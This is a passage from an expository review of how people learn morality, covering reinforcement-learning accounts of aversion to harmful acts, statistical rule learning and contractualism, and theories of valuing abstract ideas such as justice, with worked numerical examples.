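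The link to moral judgment is even weaker. Across the three groups, people whose blood vessels tightened more were less willing to harm one person to save several in hypothetical dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). But the correlation was strongest among the watchers and not statistically significant among the performers. In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues had people count backwards in sevens, and those who reacted more strongly were less willing to push someone off an overloaded lifeboat. The correlation was almost the same (−0.31), even though the counting task involved no violence. People who react strongly to stress of any kind may just be more reluctant to endorse killing.

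### Imagining the knife in one's own hand

In 1884 three English sailors were adrift in a lifeboat without food or water, and the captain cut the throat of a sick cabin boy so that the others could eat him. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, use this case to contrast two sources of condemnation, imagining being the boy and imagining holding the knife. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that imagining performing the act matters more than psychologists had assumed. Their proposal fills a gap in the action view, because disliking an act oneself is not in itself a reason to condemn somebody else for it.

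To measure the two aversions separately, Miller and colleagues asked people to rate how much certain events would upset them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Nine items described harmless acts that looked violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. Fourteen described pain without a violent act, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Another eleven described nuisances, such as hearing the birthday song 100 times in a row, so the researchers could correct for people who are easily upset. The participants then judged six dilemmas in which someone else could harm one person to save five.

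In four experiments, people's aversion to the acts predicted their condemnation better than their aversion to the suffering did. Cushman reports that this held even when people completed the questionnaire and the dilemmas two years apart. Aversion to suffering predicted condemnation weakly at best, although it correlated well with a standard measure of empathy.

However, these dilemmas are a poor test of outcome aversion. A person who hates suffering would want both to spare the one victim and to save the other five, so it is unclear which choice their empathy should favor. In a fifth experiment, the researchers instead varied how unpleasant acts would be to perform and how much suffering they would cause. Both factors made large, independent contributions to people's judgments.

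Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, points out another weakness. People who take the rule "Do not kill" very seriously might both condemn killing in dilemmas and dislike pretending to kill on stage. The correlation would then exist even if the dislike had no influence on the judgment.

### Learning to spare a stranger

None of these experiments observed people while they learned. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) observed people learning to avoid painful electric shocks. Its analysis covers 36 people who each made 272 choices. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant, and in others for a stranger. A tenth of the shocks were actually delivered at the end.

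On each trial, a participant chose between two images. Each image usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30% of the time it led to the other image's zone. In that zone, the participant chose between two more images and found out whether that choice led to a shock. The chances of a shock changed gradually throughout, so people had to keep learning.

The unusual trials reveal how someone learns. Suppose image A normally leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner switches to B because A led to a shock. A model-based learner stays with A because they know that B is the usual way into the yellow zone.

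People did some of both. The researchers estimated a weight ω that runs from 0 for a purely model-free learner to 1 for a purely model-based one:

value = ω × model-based value + (1 − ω) × model-free value

The average weight on the model-based value was 0.55 when the shocks were for the participants themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. If, after the unlucky trial, the model-based value of staying with A is +1 and the model-free value is −1, the total is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1 for one's own shocks and 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 for the stranger's. This difference can change a close choice, but both kinds of learning contribute about equally in either case.

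The difference arose because people switched more often after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves. They did not treat the two differently after trials without pain, which makes it less likely that they were just paying less attention when choosing for the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues do not rule out this kind of explanation. They also mention that people who seem model-free in such tasks may be using a more complicated model.

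Participants who relied more on model-free learning for the stranger were also more opposed to harming innocent people for the greater good (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman would expect. But when participants rated the wrongness of 23 harmful acts, the results were the opposite of what he would expect. People who showed more signs of model-free learning gave more weight to how much suffering an act caused, but not significantly more to how unpleasant the act would be to perform.

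This is less strange given Cushman's concession about reward. The participants were learning to avoid images, and choosing an image was bad only because of another person's pain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people store values for actions when others are at risk, and it suggests that these values can come from caring about an outcome.

### Three systems with a vote each

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, argued that a third system is also involved, the Pavlovian system, which is an unlearned tendency to hold back when a bad outcome is expected. In this account, each system's output counts for or against an action, and the sum determines how likely a person is to choose it.

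Crockett compares Footbridge with a version in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the large man. He falls onto the track and dies just as he would after a push, but people are much more willing to accept it. Suppose the model-based vote for acting is +4 in both cases, for a net gain of four lives, and the Pavlovian vote is −2. The model-free vote is −3 for pushing a person and 0 for flipping a switch. The totals are −1 for the push and +2 for the trapdoor. A standard formula turns a total V into a probability of acting:

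P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

This gives illustrative figures of 27% for the push and 88% for the trapdoor. Crockett also suggests that the Pavlovian response against physical contact may be stronger, because people expect screams and blood.

Several findings fit this account. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine the systems' values, are more willing to accept pushing someone. People under stress are less willing, perhaps because stress shifts control towards model-free habits. A drug that boosts serotonin also makes people less willing, and Crockett connects serotonin with Pavlovian predictions. But Miller and colleagues note that the drug had this effect only in people who were already high in empathy, which would also be expected if the drug made them more upset by suffering. And unless researchers can measure the three votes separately, they can fit almost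 any pattern of judgments by adjusting the votes.

As an alternative to adding up the systems' votes, *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* proposes that a higher-level system chooses which one to use in a given situation, and that people learn this choice, too, from its results.

May and colleagues suggest giving people the trolley problem repeatedly to find out whether their aversion to pushing is learned or evolved. The aversion would be model-free if people gradually changed their minds, and Pavlovian if they did not.

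This is a good idea, but it would be hard to carry out. A model-free learner learns from results, so participants would need to see what happens after they choose, rather than just answer the same question again. They might, say, push someone in a simulation and see five people walk away. This might also take many rounds. Suppose pushing starts with a stored value of −8 and each successful rescue feels like +4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value turns positive after 11 rescues, but with a rate of 0.01 it takes 110. Someone who still refused after 20 rounds could therefore have either kind of aversion. A change of mind would also be ambiguous, since people might have reasoned their way to it. Crockett also allows that people can learn which things to expect harm from, even if their reflex to hold back is fixed.

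### Unpleasant but not wrong

One of Ayars's three main objections to Cushman's theory is that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. Someone may dread driving after a crash, or hate an errand that always goes badly. Ayars imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee in a favourite café when an armed robber comes in and threatens to shoot the customers. Sam expected a pleasant morning, so the prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a café again. But it would be odd for Sam to feel guilty about having coffee or to look down on people who do. The volunteers who smacked a doll against a table likewise reacted strongly to an act that they surely did not think was immoral.

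Imagining oneself in another person's place does not help here. Sam can imagine sitting in a café and will find it horrible, but still has nothing against the other customers.

A defender might say that an aversion is moral only if it comes from other people's suffering, while Sam's comes from fear. But a simple model-free learner cannot distinguish the two, because it stores only a number, such as the overseer's −7.5 for uneven splits, and not the reason for it. The defender could keep this reply only by adding a record of where each value came from, which would make the theory less simple.

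Ayars considers a better reply that combines the aversion with a rule. People would condemn the push in Footbridge because they recognise that it breaks a rule against intentional harm and because pushing feels bad. This deals with Sam, who has the bad feeling but no rule against cafés. Cushman seems to have moved in this direction. According to May and colleagues, Cushman's later work combines the model-free system with a body of moral rules. Cushman (2015) also acknowledges that morality often feels like an absolute constraint, unlike ordinary personal concerns, and treats this feeling as still unexplained. But adding rules gives up much of the theory's appeal, which was that it explained moral judgment without assuming that people carry complicated rules in their heads.

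### Different childhoods, similar judgments

Ayars sees little sign that people with different experiences judge pushing differently, as they should if people learn to condemn it from its results. About 90% of people in one large study condemned the push in Footbridge, and even three-year-olds condemn it. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, so they have had more chances to learn that force ends badly. Yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. Researchers have also found little or no difference in these judgments between cultures or levels of education, although exposure to violence varies widely.

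Ayars points out that if girls had a stronger inborn aversion to violence that made up for their lack of experience, that aversion would explain what Cushman attributes to learning.

A more promising reply is that a little experience is enough. Ayars mentions this reply and asks for evidence, and the learning rule provides some support. Suppose every push has a result worth −10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The stored value is about −9.6 after 30 pushes and −10 after 300. Ten times as much experience makes almost no difference because the rule tracks the average result. A fairer test would compare children whose pushing usually got them into trouble with children whose pushing usually got them the toy.

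Some children have hardly pushed anyone, and very few people have pushed a man off a bridge, but Cushman thinks people can also learn from watching others and from being told what happens. Crockett adds that the model-based system could train the model-free one by running through imagined cases. The evidence for model-free learning by observation was still tentative when Ayars wrote. Some studies found the relevant signals in the striatum, though they tended to be weaker than those from direct experience, and other studies did not find them.

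People with psychopathic traits may be a better comparison than men and women. They react less to others' distress, have trouble learning from punishment, and are more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several. Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, links the traits to these judgments through a weaker aversion to harmful acts. Cushman's theory predicts this pattern in people who learn poorly from others' pain, but an inborn lack of aversion would also produce it.

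Cushman's theory also implies that typical ways of hurting people should seem worse than unusual ones. In an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, people's blood pressure rose more when they were about to pull the trigger of a fake gun by hand than when they were about to pull it with a string. But moral judgments may not follow this bodily reaction. Ayars cites a study in which people were just as likely to condemn pushing the man off the bridge with a long pole, an unusual method, as pushing him by hand. Ayars also doubts that a light nudge would seem any better than a hard shove if the man were already standing at the edge.

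### Harm as a means

People also distinguish between using someone's death and merely foreseeing it. Most think it is worse to bomb civilians to frighten a government than to bomb an arms factory and kill the civilians next door. The physical act may be identical, so assigning a low value to "drop a bomb" cannot explain the difference.

Cushman proposes that choosing a goal can count as an action. To make a sandwich, a person sets the subgoal of getting cheese, and to do that, the further subgoal of opening the refrigerator. A model-free system could learn that "get cheese" is a good subgoal to choose when making a sandwich, without representing why. The plan in Footbridge includes the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to bad outcomes when chosen in the past, while the subgoal in Switch, "divert a train", has no such history.

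Ayars replies that this compares the wrong things. Anyone who reads the Switch case knows that diverting the train will kill a man, so the question is why "harm a person, as a goal" should have a lower value than "harm a person, as a foreseen side effect". The model-free system could sort actions only by their goals, but Miller and colleagues themselves say that people can attach bad feelings to actions defined by foreseen consequences. Experiments on how people learn the value of goals do not settle this either, because participants also foresaw the results they aimed at.

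Or perhaps intended harm has had worse results in people's lives than harm that was only foreseen. The victim suffers the same injury either way, so the difference would have to come from punishment. Ayars doubts that children are punished much less for harm they foresee but don't intend. A child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that the other toys will fall and break, will still get in trouble. Adults excuse foreseen harm mainly when it is unavoidable and serves a much greater good, and such cases are rare in childhood.

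Crockett's explanation, which does not depend on different histories, is that people thinking through a decision tree tend to stop following a branch once they reach something awful. Suppose this *pruning* halves the weight of the awful event and everything after it on the branch, and each life counts as 1. In Switch, the one death and the five rescues are on separate branches, so the value of acting is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue happens only through the death, so both lose weight and the value is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. Acting therefore looks less attractive when the death is a means, even though the same number of people die.

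This avoids Ayars's objection, as Ayars partly acknowledges by calling it less applicable to Crockett. But the explanation then no longer relies on stored values for actions. In Crockett's account, the person thinks about outcomes but doesn't give some of them their full weight. Defending Cushman's version would require an experiment in which people learn to avoid an action when a bad result is its goal, but not when the same result is an obvious side effect.

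### When the action is as broad as "harm a person"

Cushman's account also requires values on abstract actions because most people have never poisoned anyone, and tipping powder into a glass is usually harmless. If they condemn poisoning because of a stored value, that value must attach to something like "poison a person" or "harm a person". Cushman extends the idea to thinking. There is evidence that model-free circuits help control what people hold in mind. A poker player, for example, might learn to keep "suppress emotions" in mind during a game and drop it over beers afterwards. A moral rule could acquire value in the same way, if applying it is a mental action that has had good results.

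This makes the theory much more flexible, but it blurs the line between actions and outcomes. To see that tipping powder into a glass is poisoning, you have to predict what the powder will do. Cushman can still argue that the systems differ after this step. Once someone has recognised the act as harming a person, the stored value counts against it equally whether the harm saves nobody or five people.

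It also brings the theory close to the view that people value ideas. Suppose an overseer has stored a low value for "treat equals unequally" and discovers that their usual way of rounding shares always leaves the same worker one token short. If they object to the rounding at once, before anyone has complained, they behave as if they valued equality as an idea, because the rounding gets its value from the concept it falls under.

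A moral value attached to the action "treat equals unequally" guides an overseer's choices, and perhaps their judgments of other people's choices, but it gives them no reason to mind an inequality that nobody chose. If a flood ruins one worker's tokens and spares the other's, and the overseer can do nothing about it, they have no bad act to object to, though someone who cares about equality itself may still be sorry about the inequality.

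## The view that people learn rules and ways of deciding

Some researchers think that people acquire much of their morality as rules, such as "Divide equally after equal work". This rule is more general than any single act and more definite than an ideal such as justice. An overseer can apply it to ten tokens or to a week's wages, and it is usually clear whether they have followed it. Unlike a low stored value for giving 8/2, which is only a number, a rule has content that people can teach in one sentence, argue about and apply to new cases. Other researchers have found that people also learn which way of deciding to trust, such as going by the rules or weighing costs against benefits.

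### Working out how far a rule reaches

Children seldom hear a rule in full. A father scolds his son for grabbing another child's ball, and the boy has to work out what he did wrong. The rule might be that nobody may take another child's toy, or that nobody may let another child lose a toy, which would also make it wrong to watch the ball roll into the road and do nothing. People generally settle on the narrow reading of such rules. They think the rule against stealing forbids them to steal, but not that it obliges them to prevent thefts.

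Researchers have usually explained such distinctions by emotion, or by an innate moral grammar like the innate knowledge of language that Noam Chomsky proposed. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue instead that children could infer the narrow reading from evidence. Their explanation relies on the *size principle*. If two hypotheses fit all the examples and were equally plausible to begin with, the one that covers fewer cases is more probable. The same principle may also play a part in how children learn words. A child who hears "dog" many times, always for dogs, can conclude that it does not mean "animal".

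Say that the rule against taking toys covers 10 kinds of incident, and that the wider rule covers these and 10 more in which someone merely stands by. If the child hears about a random sample of violations, any particular kind of taking has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. Each example of taking therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule:

odds after n examples = starting odds × 2ⁿ

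If the odds start even, four examples raise them to 16 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule, a probability of about 94%. The examples are also consistent with the wide rule, but if that rule were true, it would be a strange coincidence that all four culprits had taken something and none had just stood by. A single scolding for standing by would eliminate the narrow rule.

This would explain how children can arrive at rules narrower than a utilitarian one, which would count the loss of a toy as equally bad however it happened. According to Cushman, people judge omissions less harshly because punishment trains the brain to inhibit actions. On the statistical account, they do so because they have little evidence that their rules cover omissions.

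In one of Nichols and colleagues' experiments, participants learned of a single violation, in which someone had intentionally caused an outcome, and concluded that the rule forbade causing this outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone is too weak to explain this, since in the toy example one case raises the narrow rule's probability only from 50% to 67%. An innate bias towards narrow rules could make up the difference. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have instead learned what rules are generally like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such a belief an *overhypothesis*. Someone who has found only one colour in each of many bags of marbles needs to draw just one marble from a new bag to guess the colour of the rest. Likewise, if nine in ten of the rules a person knows forbid only causing something, the odds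 that the next rule is narrow start at 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. An innate bias would produce the same answer, but a learned expectation should weaken in someone who meets a long series of wider rules.

In *Rational rules*, a book on moral learning, Nichols extends the approach to acts that no rule mentions. People tend to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed, which is a sensible inference if their teachers list prohibitions. If a host lists three rooms that a guest should stay out of, this implies that the other rooms are open, whereas a list of three rooms the guest may use suggests that the others are off limits.

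The size principle assumes that examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids, but they may not be. Adults might scold children more often for grabbing things than for standing by, because grabbing is easier to notice. The boy would then hear only about grabbing under either rule, and he could not learn from the examples which one his father has in mind. The calculation also starts with two candidate rules and does not explain how the child came to have them.

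### Broken rules and bad feelings

Nichols and the philosopher Ron Mallon proposed in 2006 that people condemn an act as wrong, all things considered, when it both breaks a rule and provokes a strong emotional response. On their account, emotion is needed because knowing what a rule covers does not make people mind when somebody breaks it. Sam's dread of cafés would not count as condemnation because it involves no broken rule.

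Nichols and Mallon tested the other half of the idea with a domestic version of Footbridge. A mother forbids her children to break the cups on the counter. A toy truck is about to run over several cups, and her daughter can stop it only by throwing another cup at it. Most participants said that the girl broke the rule but that her action was all right, all things considered. The case has the same structure as Footbridge, and Nichols and Mallon attribute the milder verdict to emotion, since a broken cup upsets people much less than a dead man.

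Cups also differ from people in other ways. The mother presumably made her rule to protect the cups, and would be glad to lose one instead of several. Nobody thinks a cup has a right not to be thrown. The participants could therefore have excused the girl by considering the rule's purpose, without their feelings making any difference. The experiment is better evidence that people can see an act as a breach of a rule and still approve of it, which is a problem for any theory that equates moral judgment with checking for violations. It also doesn't explain why people keep some rules almost regardless of the benefits of breaking them, including rules that protect what psychologists call protected values.

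### Learning whether to trust rules

*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to separate learning about an act from learning about a strategy. A friend asks what you think of their outfit for a party, and becomes upset when you say truthfully that it is out of fashion. The next day your spouse asks what you think of the dinner. You have never criticised this dinner, so you have no past result to judge that act by. But if you have stored a value for honesty as a way of handling such questions, your friend's reaction will have lowered it, and tact will seem a better choice.

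In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder tested whether people learn in this way about two broad strategies, following moral rules and weighing costs against benefits. The reward in their experiments was the consequence of the participant's own choice. Participants became more likely to use a strategy again when its results were better than expected, and less likely when they were worse. Lieder (2026), in *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, reports that in all four experiments participants moved towards whichever strategy had produced consequences they judged morally better. In a separate experiment, what participants had learned carried over to a decision about donating real money. The donation was a different kind of choice, so they could not have made it by repeating an act that had worked before.

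Tahmasebi and colleagues then asked whether such learning is model-free or model-based. Their 130 participants each made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous germs. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might explode and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. The boss had told employees always to obey the closure signs, so choosing the reservoir followed the rules, while choosing the closed track put fewer lives at risk. On 30% of the trials, a computer error sent the wagon the other way.

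The errors serve the same purpose as the unusual transitions in Lockwood and colleagues' shock experiment, because the two kinds of learning favour opposite choices after an error. When the computer had worked properly, participants repeated their previous choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning had cancelled each other out. The estimated weight on model-based learning averaged 45%, though it varied a lot between people.

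These effects are small, and it is doubtful whether they concern strategies. Every trial used the same dilemma, so participants could have learned about the two tracks, or even about two keys on the keyboard. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the earlier learning had transferred to other dilemmas.

It is also debatable whether weighing costs and benefits always favoured the closed track. The chance of a bad result on each track drifted between 25% and 75%. When the reservoir was at its safest, sending the wagon there meant an expected 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 deaths, against up to 0.75 on the closed track. A participant who had noticed this and counted lives would choose the reservoir, which the researchers would record as a decision to follow the rules.

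If people learn to trust strategies, which ones they trust depends largely on the results they notice. Lieder reports that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more weight, while those who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. Guiding people through structured reflection on the most significant consequences of a past decision reduced this bias and made them more willing to help strangers in need. Lieder thinks the same process can explain historical changes in how much people care about outsiders. This is a much bigger claim, because laws, trade and religion also changed over the centuries.

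On this account, a person can follow rules strictly and still get all their moral rewards from outcomes. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that when people are often wrong about what their actions will cause, following rules may even lead to better outcomes than trying to calculate the outcomes. For example, an overseer who has tried to reward effort but repeatedly misjudged it might be wise to go back to equal shares.

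### Where a norm enters a decision

In Morris and Cushman's framework, "following a rule" can mean many things. For example, a norm of equal pay could influence an overseer's decision-making at four or more points.

| What the norm changes | What happens when the overseer divides the tokens | How one might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The options considered | An 8/2 split never comes to mind | Suggest 8/2 and see whether the overseer is tempted |
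| The reward | The overseer thinks of 8/2 and finds it unpleasant in itself | Promise secrecy, which should make no difference |
| The stored value | Past reprimands have left 8/2 with a low value | Remove the reprimands, after which the reluctance should slowly fade |
| The policy | The overseer splits evenly without comparing options | Offer a bonus for 8/2, which the overseer may overlook at first |

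The first possibility is easy to miss because people don't visibly struggle with an option they never think of. Most people in a restaurant just ask for the bill. They don't weigh the benefits of leaving without paying against the cost to the owner, so it would be misleading to say that they value honesty more than the money. The same people might behave quite differently if a friend pointed out that they could leave by the back door.

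The policy can also change without any change in how good the person thinks each option is. Drivers keep to one side of the road thousands of times without considering the other. One norm could work in several of these places, or work differently in two overseers. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews argue for this kind of variety and doubt that a single mechanism produces all the behaviour that people call norm-following. If they are right, we may learn little about other norms from an experiment on one.

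### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

None of this explains why people have the rules they have. Levine and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, suggest that in moral thinking people aim for agreements that would benefit everyone involved, and that rules approximate those agreements with less time and effort. "Contractualism" is the philosophical view that right and wrong depend on what people would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and mental effort. Ideally, people would settle each case by bargaining, but they seldom have time. Instead, they can imagine how the bargaining would go, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing, or apply a rule that has worked well before.

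The choice between these methods depends on how much is at stake. Suppose that working out what both workers would agree to produces a division worth 10 but takes effort equivalent to 4, while an even split is worth 8 on average and takes effort equivalent to 1. After subtracting effort, the rule is better, by 7 to 6. If the stakes are ten times as high and the effort is the same, thinking it through is better, by 96 to 79. The theory therefore predicts that people will rely on rules in routine matters and reconsider them when a case is unusual or important.

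The theory also suggests a simple explanation of the teacup experiment. The girl may throw the cup because her mother would have agreed to it, and the rule was only a stand-in for what the mother wanted. Footbridge is harder to explain, because the stakes are very high and most people still refuse to push. A defender could answer that a hypothetical death has no real stakes, or that people would never agree to live among neighbours who are willing to push them off bridges. Railton's students, most of whom would have less trust in a friend who was willing to push, seem to have had something like the second answer in mind. The theory has more trouble with rules that protect those who cannot bargain. For example, the six-year-olds who refuse to eat meat have made no agreement with the animals, and it is unclear what the animals could offer in return.

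In a 2026 comment on the theory, the cognitive scientists Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask what form an agreement takes in the mind. They find it natural to think of an agreement as a program, built from clauses that people can recombine in new situations. But ordinary programs are too rigid. Users of "smart contracts", which are legal agreements written as computer code, have lost millions of dollars when something happened that the programmers had not foreseen. Human agreements often leave terms vague on purpose. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches without defining the word, so that later generations can decide what it covers.

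Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner therefore propose that people use probabilistic programs, which combine explicit clauses with degrees of confidence. They call this mental language a "legalese-of-thought". An overseer's rule might be "Split evenly, unless I am confident that both workers would want something else". If one worker has a sick child and the other has just offered to help, the overseer might be 95% sure that both would accept a 6/4 split. The overseer could then depart from the even split without breaking the rule.

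No experiment has tested this proposal yet, but it would fill a gap in the statistical account of learning, because a language of clauses would generate the candidate rules that the size principle compares. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner also expect a precise version to predict when people will replace a list of special cases with one general rule. But a language rich enough to express every human agreement could also express countless rules that no child ever considers, so the theory would have to explain why some rules come to mind so much more easily than others.

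### Valued or merely followed

People can learn a rule quickly without having any reason to care about it. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned arbitrary rules from feedback about which choices were morally correct. The rules were unconnected by design with any moral strategy the participants already had, but they still settled on a dominant response within 30 trials and carried it over to tasks without feedback. The researchers conclude that people's concept of morality is always under construction. But the participants may just have been giving the answers marked as correct, as they would in a quiz, without coming to believe that those answers were morally right.

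Calcott and Cushman, in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, draw a similar distinction for what people learn from others' judgments. Hearing that most people would follow the rule might only bias a person's choice for the moment, or it might change their values. The two can look identical while the person knows what others think. Only a change in values should still affect the person's choices later, when they decide alone with no information about the majority.

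Even a lasting value may be only instrumental. Maier, Cheung and Lieder's participants adjusted their trust in rules according to the results, as people do with weather forecasts. Someone who valued a rule for itself would regret losing it even after it stopped being useful.

How people react when a rule changes may therefore be better evidence of what they value than how faithfully they keep it. A driver who takes the ferry from France to England switches to the left side of the road without feeling that the English are doing something wrong. An overseer used to giving equal shares, who moves to a workshop where the oldest worker always gets eight tokens, may obey the new rule just as carefully but continue to resent it. The overseer no longer follows the old rule but still cares about something, perhaps the fairness that equal shares were supposed to achieve.

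## The view that moral value attaches to abstract ideas

If the overseer in the new workshop still cares about fairness, they care about something that no longer depends on the rule or the workplace they learned it from. Some philosophers and psychologists think people can value ideas this abstract. The view is attractive because people recognise injustice in wages, prison sentences and turns on a swing, which have nothing visible in common, and often in kinds of cases they have never met. Someone who values the idea of justice only has to see that it applies to a new case.

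### Liking justice, enjoying it and wanting it

"She values justice" can mean at least three things. She may like the concept itself, so that the word or the thought of it feels good. She may find situations rewarding because she sees them as just. Or she may want justice to be done, even where she will never hear about it.

Liking the word "justice" and caring about just outcomes often go together, but they don't have to. A politician who puts the word in the title of a tax bill is relying on people's good feelings about it, and a voter may like the title but feel nothing when two workers get equal pay. A tired judge may associate the word with paperwork and still want every defendant to get the right verdict.

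A hypothetical pill that makes every division of tokens look fair shows the difference between enjoying justice and wanting it. An overseer who only enjoys seeing fairness has a good reason to take the pill, but one who wants the workers to be treated fairly has a good reason to refuse, because it would give a short-changed worker no more tokens and would stop the overseer from noticing. Most writers who think people can value justice defend only one or two of these claims.

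### Haas's evaluative mind

Haas thinks the mind constantly rates things as better or worse, and calls this process *valuation*. It is "subpersonal", meaning that people do not do it deliberately. It also depends on the person's goals and circumstances. Coffee is valuable first thing in the morning to someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night to someone who wants to sleep.

In Haas's account, valuation helps the mind select what to perceive, remember and do. For example, in binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture and people see the two alternately. If experimenters have paired one picture with a reward, people tend to see that picture first or for longer. People are also more likely to remember to do a task when they will be paid for it. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, tend to be worse at remembering to do tasks.

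Haas lists many things to which the mind can attribute reward and value: objects, states, state-action pairs, policies, and inner conditions such as feelings and moods. An overseer could therefore value equal holdings, the act of sharing and the rule of equal shares at the same time. The list does not mention abstract ideas. The suggestion in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's article that minds also attend to equality and justice is closest to the claim that value attaches to the concept of justice. But attending to justice does not imply wanting it to be done. A lawyer who earns a fee for every discrimination case will soon learn to notice inequality, whether or not they object to it.

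The evidence for valuation comes mostly from perception, memory and choices about money. *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* (Haas, 2019) extends the idea to moral judgment. Haas compares the inference to "lots and lots of swans are white", which is a good reason to expect the next swan to be white but no guarantee. The philosopher Joshua May had argued that people must infer moral judgments from rules, because their judgments take into account consequences, personal harm and other factors. Haas replies that general valuation mechanisms could explain the same findings. If so, people may not need a special faculty for morality, but that wouldn't settle whether they value justice or only things like lives and money.

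Haas has also proposed a "moral gridworld", a simulated environment in which an artificial agent learns to balance profit against fair dealing in the ultimatum game. Suppose the agent gets one point for each token it keeps and a bonus of four points for an even split. With ten tokens, an even split earns it 5 + 4 = 9 points and keeping eight earns it 8, so it learns to share. Haas cautions that the ultimatum game appears to track fairness but does not thereby explain how fairness works. The game provides a benchmark of human behaviour for the agent to match. In this example, the programmer has also already defined fairness as equal numbers of tokens, so the agent doesn't need an idea of fairness.

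In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), including Haas, propose a test that researchers could apply to both artificial agents and people. They reason that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the agent has to give up more for it. The agent in the example would fail, because if each token were worth ten points, it would earn 54 points by sharing and 80 by keeping eight. But a programmer could make it pass by raising the bonus to a million, without improving its grasp of fairness. A person who sincerely cares about justice may also fail the test if acting justly would ruin them.

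### The paradox of reward

An artificial agent playing a video game can receive the game's points directly as reward. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) points out that animals receive no such reward from nature. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain as sensations, like the colour of the apple, and the animal itself must work out that they are good. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

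Evolved pleasure in certain sensations may explain how people come to value food and water, but it is a less plausible explanation of moral concerns. A hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian than to other people, although it tastes the same, and it would be odd to treat the vegetarian's convictions as part of the environment. Justice is even harder to explain this way, because it has no taste or smell that people could have evolved to enjoy.

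Juechems and Summerfield's answer is that people create rewards by having setpoints, not only for temperature and hydration but also for things like financial stability, physical health and "moral worth". Reward is the progress a person makes towards these targets:

reward = distance before − distance after

With two dimensions, one way to measure the distance is like measuring a straight line on a map:

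distance = √(gap in moral worth² + gap in financial security²)

Suppose an overseer is 3 points short of their target for moral worth and 4 short of their target for financial security. The distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the tokens fairly closes the moral gap but not the financial one, so the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If the overseer had already met their financial target, the same act would reduce the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. The theory therefore predicts that good deeds are less satisfying to people with more pressing needs.

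It also has the stranger consequence that a person can have too much moral worth. If the overseer has already reached the moral target, and another good deed takes them 3 points past it, the distance grows from 4 to 5 and the reward is −1. This is odd, even if some people may feel that they have done enough good for one day. Juechems and Summerfield could avoid this consequence by treating the moral target as a minimum or by placing it out of reach.

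Some evidence suggests that people work towards targets. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more by staying out. In an experiment, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and tended to choose whichever animal they had fewer of. But the experimenters paid them according to the smaller of the two numbers, so they had a good reason to keep the zoo balanced whatever their own goals were. None of this evidence is about moral targets. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with targets, since hungry animals will drink saccharine water, which does not feed them.

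Even if people do have a setpoint for moral worth, having one is not quite the same as valuing justice, because the moral worth dimension describes the overseer, not the workers. If a flood ruined one worker's tokens, the overseer's moral worth would not change. To explain why the overseer might still be upset, the theory would need another dimension for how fair the workshop is. The mathematics allows this, and progress on that dimension would be rewarding because the overseer sees it as progress towards justice.

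The theory also leaves open why anyone would have that target. Reinforcement learning normally explains goals by the rewards they lead to, but here the goals produce the rewards, so that explanation would be circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals serve other goals and that people pick up others from friends or advertising. They say they do not know how people set goals, and suspect the process is partly arbitrary. Rigoli (2026) argues in *On the origin of the reward function* that people can learn to value things for their own sake that they were once indifferent to, partly because they adopt the ends they see others pursue.

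### Wanting as a kind of learning

The reward theory of desire is the most direct attempt to explain what it would be to want justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) traces it from the philosopher Fred Dretske to Schroeder, who claims that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Arpaly and Schroeder build a theory of moral psychology on this idea in *In Praise of Desire*.

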